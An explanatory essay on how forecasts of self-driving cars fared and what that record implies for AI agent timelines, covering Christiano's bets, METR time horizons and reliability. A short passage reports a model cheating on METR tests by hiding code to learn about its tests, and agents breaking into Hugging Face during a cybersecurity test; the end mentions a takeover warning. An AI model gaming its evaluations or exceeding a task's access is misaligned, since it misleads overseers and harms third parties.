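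A written prediction can change when it is restated later. The original list and the 2020 scorecard give 2022 as the earliest year for a first, restricted driverless taxi service in a major city, while both of the 2026 posts give 2021. The discrepancy barely matters here, because Waymo's first paid driverless rides came before either date but in a suburban area, and Brooks had already argued that the Phoenix suburb of Chandler wasn't a major city. It is still a good reason to keep a dated copy of the original.

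Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall. He had expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but now seriously doubts this will happen by then.

### Christiano's bet

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet money at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, then lowered it to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 and to less than 50% by 2018.

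With a 60% chance of winning, an even-odds bet has an expected profit of 20 cents for every dollar staked. Christiano said he mainly wanted to test a general principle rather than make money. The principle was that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they assume a technology's present limits will last. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. Nearly everyone he asked in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy.

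He lost every bet. By July 2023 only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly qualified. Cruise had opened, started testing or announced services in several other cities, but even a generous count that included services with waiting lists or night-only hours came to about eight cities. His dozen bets were all on the same event, so they count as only one failed forecast.

Looking back, Christiano thought that he should have said 30% to 40% on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The second claim sounds like an excuse, since a 10% forecaster would have scored 0.01 and he scored 0.36. But a good forecast has to be judged by how it would do on average. If the true chance was 35%, then

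| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The forecasts of 60% and 10% are equally far from 35%, so their average scores are the same. This supports Christiano only if the true chance was about 35%, which nobody can observe. The outcome itself is only weak evidence that 10% was right. A sceptic who gave a 10% chance of ten cities put the chance of failure at 90%, and Christiano put it at 40%. A reader who trusted both equally beforehand should therefore go from 50% to about 69% confident in the sceptic.

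Christiano argued that the deadline could have been either met or missed. He said the technology and regulations were already good enough for deployment, so the number of cities depended on details such as how fast companies chose to expand. He added that the pandemic had set back ride-hailing. He guessed that events had turned out about as well as one should have expected, and did not claim to have been unlucky.

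He then made a new forecast. His median for driverless rides open to the public in ten of the 50 largest US cities was 2.5 years, or January 2026. Some of the original bets had used stricter terms, which also required a service to cover more than half of a city's commutes after allowing for bad weather. His median under those terms was 3.5 years, or January 2027. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years but changed both within a minute of posting, and he mentioned this to show how stable the numbers were.

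At the start of 2026, Waymo operated in five cities and Zoox ran a small service in Las Vegas, so the event had not happened by the first median date. By one count, Waymo was operating in ten metropolitan areas by June, although Brooks wrote that summer as if the tenth were still to come. By November it had 13 operating areas. The date also depends on what counts as a city. Orlando, one of Waymo's planned additions for 2026, isn't among the 50 largest, but San Jose is, and Waymo's Bay Area service extends to it. On any of these counts, Christiano's median was about five to ten months early. This is a good result, because an event should come later than a forecaster's median half the time.

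The stricter version is still undecided. Most of Waymo's cities have little snow, so weather shouldn't disqualify many of them, but several are new, and ten probably won't cover half of all commutes by January. Christiano also said in 2023 that he would take the original bet again at even odds with a deadline of July 2028, and he would have won it about two years early.

### Scoring the pessimists

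Pessimistic forecasts are often hard to score because they don't give dates. Understanding AI quotes Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal, who wrote in 2021 that self-driving cars "could be decades away", and Bloomberg's Max Chafkin, who wrote in 2022 that they "are going nowhere". Waymo was already selling driverless rides when they wrote this. If Mims meant a private car that can go anywhere, he may yet be right, and because he wrote "could be", an earlier arrival wouldn't prove him wrong. Chafkin's claim looks wrong under any ordinary reading.

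In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* called sceptics "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The article was generalising from the failure of one company, Cruise, which GM closed at the end of the year. Waymo kept going and was operating in ten cities within about two and a half years.

Sceptics would have been easier to judge if they had given probabilities. Someone who in 2021 gave a 10% chance of driverless cars operating in ten cities by the end of 2026 would have received a Brier score of 0.81, as bad as that of an optimist who gave a 90% chance to something that didn't happen.

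Some cautious forecasts have held up well. The chip designer Arm said in 2018 that production of fully autonomous cars for consumers could come as late as 2027. That was later than Musk's dates but now looks slightly too early. In 2023 Understanding AI argued that opinion had become too pessimistic and expected Waymo and Cruise to expand significantly within a year or two. It was right about Waymo but wrong about Cruise. It also quoted the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who said he would not be surprised if each company was in 10 to 12 cities by the end of 2025. By then Waymo was in five, and Cruise no longer existed.

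### Why so many dates were too early

People at Waymo and Tesla misjudged the difficulty. Musk admitted this, and Waymo's staff discussed the missing 1% among themselves, when they had no reason to impress customers. Waymo also arranged in 2018 to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars and about 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but its whole fleet was still below 4,000 vehicles in June 2026. Large orders usually suggest sincere belief, but these are weaker evidence because Waymo described the agreements as "fluid and subject to change".

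The planning fallacy, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. It can happen even when the problem isn't unusually hard. Brooks's example is SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, which built on decades of earlier rocketry. In 2011 the company announced a first flight for 2013, but it was still preparing for that flight at the start of 2018, about seven years into a two-year plan. The same overrun factor of 3.5 would turn Cruise's one-year plan into three and a half years, close to the four it took. It would turn Waymo's 18 months into a little over five years, leaving about three and a half years of the actual delay unexplained.

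That comparison rests on one rocket, so it can't really separate the planning fallacy from misjudged difficulty. Comparing insiders with outsiders might help, because people are thought to be worse at planning their own projects than at judging other people's. But the evidence conflicts. Waymo's insiders were much too optimistic, while the insiders Christiano consulted were more cautious than he was, even though he had no project to defend.

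Incentives are easier to detect. Tesla was selling a package called Full Self-Driving that did not yet make cars fully self-driving, and predicting an early date helped sales. The penalty for missing the date was small. In 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's timelines, accepting the company's argument that the timelines were corporate puffery. Urmson, who also had partners to win over, told Sequoia Capital that founders have to resist the temptation to sugarcoat.

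An honest forecaster who discovers that a problem is harder than expected should push the predicted date back by more than the time that has passed. Christiano's probability fell as the evidence came in. Musk's forecasts stayed one or two years ahead for eight years, even after he admitted his mistake. Misjudged difficulty can explain his first few forecasts, but not easily why the later ones didn't look further ahead. Incentives or an optimistic temperament could explain that, but the record doesn't show which.

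Selective memory makes past forecasts look worse than they were. Suppose 100 people predict the year of some event, and their dates are spread evenly from 2018 to 2037, five for each year. Journalists quote only the ten earliest predictions, which are all for 2018 or 2019. The event happens at the end of 2027. Half the group expected it by then, so the group was well centred, but every forecast people remember was too early. Christiano thinks something like this happened with self-driving. Most of the experts he spoke to in 2016 were sceptical, and he attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk.

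Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus reduce this problem because they record dull forecasts as well as bold ones and set the rules for resolving each question in advance. Their questions still depend on definitions, such as whether a taxi with remote assistance counts as driverless.

Luck played some part in the delay. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and people who worked at Waymo told Autoblog that Alphabet became extremely cautious afterwards. The pandemic also slowed the industry. But even if it caused two full years of delay, without it the industry would still have reached ten cities at least six months after Christiano's deadline. Brooks observes that outside events happen all the time and usually delay new technology, so a forecast should allow for them.

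### What a forecaster should change

The simplest way to check a predicted date is to estimate how much of the work would already have to be done. Tesla had been developing Autopilot for more than seven years when Musk predicted it would succeed within another year. If progress was steady, the project would have had to be about seven-eighths finished. A forecaster who can't justify such a fraction should predict a later date.

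After a missed deadline, the new forecast should usually predict a longer wait than the old one did. The Pareto curve in the previous section implies this when the rate of effort is steady. Repeating "next year" makes sense only if something specific has changed, such as a new method that has already reduced failures on the road.

The size of the correction depends on who made the forecast. Company announcements have had overrun factors of about four to six, although Waymo has become more reliable since it began repeating its own work in new cities. Christiano's factor was about 1.4, because ten cities took a little over ten years instead of seven and a quarter. Applying 1.4 to the illustrative forecast for Tesla would move its median from early 2032 to spring 2034. That correction may be too large, because the forecast already allows for slow progress and for a trend that levels off. The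 factor is also imprecise because it comes from a single bet.

Overcorrecting also causes problems. Christiano concluded that he should trust sceptical experts more, because their doubts often reflect obstacles that are hard to put into words, but he lowered his probability only from 60% to 30% or 40%. A city that believed the headlines of 2021 and 2022 might have made no plans for driverless cars, yet could have had Waymo on its streets four years later.

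## Using self-driving as a guide to other AI forecasts

People who argue about when AI will write software, do research or run an office often cite self-driving. Sceptics point to the missed dates, and optimists reply that cars were a special case. Both sides make a claim about why self-driving took so long. Its history is a good guide to another kind of work only if the same things slow that work down.

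### When the comparison is fair

Five features of a job largely determine how much of the delay seen in automating driving will recur in automating that job. The table applies them to driving and to two jobs for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks.

| | Driving | Software that the public relies on | First draft of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | Injury or death | From nothing to a leak of millions of records | Usually some rewriting |
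| Chance to check before it counts | Almost none | Good, through tests and review | Very good |
| Time to react | Under a second | Minutes to days | Hours |
| Limit on computing | What a car can carry and power | Cost | Cost |
| General ability available ready-made | Little when the work began | A lot | A lot |

If people can check an AI agent's work before using it, the agent can be useful at a success rate far too low for a driverless car. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks that take a person three hours, and a reviewer spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The average task then takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 2.1 hours, which is almost 30% less than without the agent. In this example, the agent saves time at any success rate above 17%.

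Without the reviewer, 54 of every 100 tasks would be delivered with errors. It is therefore fairer to compare supervised agents with supervised driving, and unsupervised agents with driverless cars.

### Driving as a lower bound

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks argued that slow progress on self-driving cars counts against early dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, because an AGI could drive a car and so can't arrive before self-driving does. Urmson had estimated that self-driving cars would take 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably far longer, because driving needs much less than general intelligence. He had answered 2200 in a survey of 18 experts whose average date for AGI was 2099, and he later wished he had said 2300.

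Some readers objected that cities could make driving easier by changing their roads. Brooks agreed that they probably would, but said this did not affect his argument, which compares AGI with a car that can drive on existing roads.

A forecast for self-driving puts an upper limit on a forecast for AGI only if the definition of AGI includes driving. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to a car that can drive anywhere by 2035 can't give AGI in that sense more than 20% by then. She can still give 60% to an AI that does most office work by that date. Anyone with strong reasons to expect AGI that includes driving by 2035 should also expect self-driving by then.

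Brooks's logic is stronger than his date, which relies on Urmson's figure for how long self-driving cars would take to spread. Replacing a country's cars takes decades even after the software is ready, so that figure was a poor estimate of when the software would be ready.

By 2026 AI agents were completing programming tasks that take people hours, while no car could drive everywhere a person can. Looking back on his lost bets in 2023, Christiano had written that driving could be as hard to automate as engineering or science, or harder, because evolution has made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. AGI may still require solving driving, but AI can progress at other skills before then.

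### How reliable software has to be

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that his years at Tesla had shaped his expectations for AI in general. He argued that production software has the same wide gap between demonstration and product as self-driving, because its failures can also be serious. A mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He therefore expected the same march of nines, except in casual programming, where little depends on the result. He estimated that agents would need about a decade before they could work like an employee or intern, and said this was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

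Patel gave the usual reply that self-driving cars face an unusually strict standard. He said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent required to go seven years without a mistake would also be hard to release. But he then noticed that an agent writes code constantly, so one that produced as much as 100 programmers would complete seven years of one person's work in 26 days. Karpathy added that software engineering involves a much wider range of work than driving, which is only one of thousands of things people do.

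Christiano disagreed in his 2023 retrospective. He argued that driving depends unusually on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the job is largely to avoid failing in the rare hard ones. In most other jobs, people have more chance to check their work. Software engineers, for example, can write tests and think carefully about their code instead of making a long series of snap judgements. Where exceptional moments do matter in other work, they are often opportunities to do something well. He thought that people who expected reliability to hold back software as much as driving were reading too much into one example. But he agreed with Karpathy that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than outsiders guess, and he expected to see it throughout machine learning.

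The disagreement is about how many errors the checks catch. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's code changes contains a serious security flaw, and tests and reviewers catch 99% of these flaws. One change in 10,000 then reaches users with a serious flaw, so the checks have raised reliability from 99% to 99.99%. But a company that accepts 1,000 changes a day would still release a serious flaw every ten days on average.

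Agents can also defeat the checks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same basic set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. Some failures also do damage before anyone reviews the work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Christiano is right that most work allows more checking than driving does, but these cases support Karpathy's view of the damage an unsupervised agent can do.

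### What general models bring with them

Patel's main objection was that self-driving teams spent much of their time on problems that AI developers no longer have to solve. The teams had to build reliable perception and enough common sense to understand a person waving traffic down the wrong side of a road. Today's general models already have much of this. Patel therefore compared putting AI into a new line of work to taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

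Karpathy wasn't sure how much the new models can do without extra work. He agreed that they are more general, and that a special-purpose system may even be harder to build because it isn't a by-product of something larger. But he said the models still make many mistakes and have gaps that people will need to fill.

Patel also pointed out that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of its model. Power is a limit too. Over ten hours of driving, a computer that draws 36 watts would use less than 1% of a 55 kWh battery, but one that draws a hundred times as much would use nearly two-thirds. An agent in a data centre can use a far larger model and think for an hour. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected speed to matter for office work too once millions of people use agents.

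Patel's last objection was that another copy of a model is much cheaper than another car. Karpathy readily conceded this and said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. But heavy use of the best agents is still expensive. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026 at list prices, and the tenth who used the most each used at least $23,000 worth. Cheap copying also does more to help a reliable system spread quickly than to make it reliable.

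Karpathy also expected delays from sources such as law, insurance and public opinion to carry over from cars to other uses of AI. He wondered what the office equivalent would be of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo, or of the remote worker whom passengers never see.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length by how long human experts take, usually averaging their successful attempts. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Neither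 horizon is the time an agent can work alone, and agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person.

In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives its 80% horizon as just over three hours, although Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four. A gap of this size between 50% and 80% horizons is normal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were about a fifth of 50% horizons, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

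METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its set of tasks contains too few long ones. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The true 50% horizon could be well above 16 hours, which would make the gap wider. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move any horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

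The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR (2026) notes that all are self-contained and none involves interacting with a person. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who lacks the background that makes an experienced employee faster.

### From 80% to 99%

The gap between the two horizons shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's curve is logistic, so

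odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^β

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 80% the odds are 4, so a fivefold gap makes β equal to ln 4 ÷ ln 5, or 0.86. Extending the curve gives the lengths below for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 75 minutes |
| 99% | 4.6 minutes |
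| 99.9% | 19 seconds |

Only the first two rows are close to anything METR has measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

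If so, the formula also gives the pace at which reliability improves. If horizons double every four months, the odds of success on a task of fixed length grow tenfold about every 15 months, which adds one nine once the agent is fairly reliable. With the seven-month doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025, each nine takes 27 months. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implied 20 to 30 months per nine, so METR's trend is compatible with a march of nines, possibly a faster one. But the calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and a long tail of rare failures would change that shape in the range that METR hasn't tested.

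A model with an 80% horizon of three hours fails on about a fifth of three-hour tasks, but those failures aren't necessarily random. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned to recognise the tasks it reliably completes could delegate them with little risk, but a robotaxi can't avoid the hard parts of a street once it is driving there.

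Few published tests measure this consistency. In one that does, a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would get each one right about 91% of the time. If it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, its success rate would be 62.5%. Either way, it has at most about one nine of reliability on that test.

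### Agents working without supervision

OpenAI's records are closer to real use. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the kind of work, so Patel's "new cities" evidently differ a great deal, even inside one company. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks coding the systems that serve models to users.

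These rates are far below what METR's curve predicts for a model like Mythos Preview. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR hires. The rest is presumably because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

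The rate of improvement looks better than the level of performance. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks imply that the odds of success multiplied by about 2.8 in seven months, almost exactly the increase expected from METR's curve with a four-month doubling time. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. If both are right, agents' ability to do long tasks some of the time is improving faster than their reliability on short ones, as we would expect from Karpathy's argument, though seven months of one company's estimates are not enough to settle this.

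TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to fix. That weakens Christiano's point about checking, because half an hour of review may not be enough.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can mark the answer, but this is much harder when nobody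 can quickly tell whether the work is good. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on a deliberately difficult test of professional work in 11 fields.

Other fields may not be far behind, though. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, starting from very different levels. If time horizons in some field are a hundred times shorter than in programming and also double every four months, that field is a little over two years behind. These trends are the strongest support for Patel's view that most of the ten-year problem is already solved, provided they continue and the field doesn't need many nines of reliability.

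### How far one case should move a forecast

Christiano thought that self-driving should change other AI forecasts only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to two theories, that the need for reliability slows AI in every field and that driving is a special case. If a long delay for cars was 80% likely under the first theory and 20% likely under the second, the delay should raise her confidence in the first from 50% to 80%. But if driving is special because it demands vigilance, the second theory also predicts a delay. If the delay was 60% likely under that theory, her confidence in the first should rise only to 57%.

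His own forecast changed by a similarly small amount. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert. He said that self-driving had made him less confident, but not enough to go below 30%. He also noticed that people who worked on cars had found his bet too optimistic, while the AGI researchers he most respected found 30% too low.

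AI may also speed up its own development, which cars can't do. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's ten-year forecast assumes progress will continue at roughly its past rate. A year later, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on certain tasks, and that AI's own help might explain about 80% of the acceleration. If nine years of Karpathy's decade remained in October 2026 and all the work went twice as fast, the decade's work would be finished in spring 2031 instead of autumn 2035.

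That finding is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Even if the speed has doubled, forecasters can't calculate how long the remaining work will take without knowing how much there is.

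In November 2026, Christiano said he expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause, according to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that a plan should also work if full automation takes longer.
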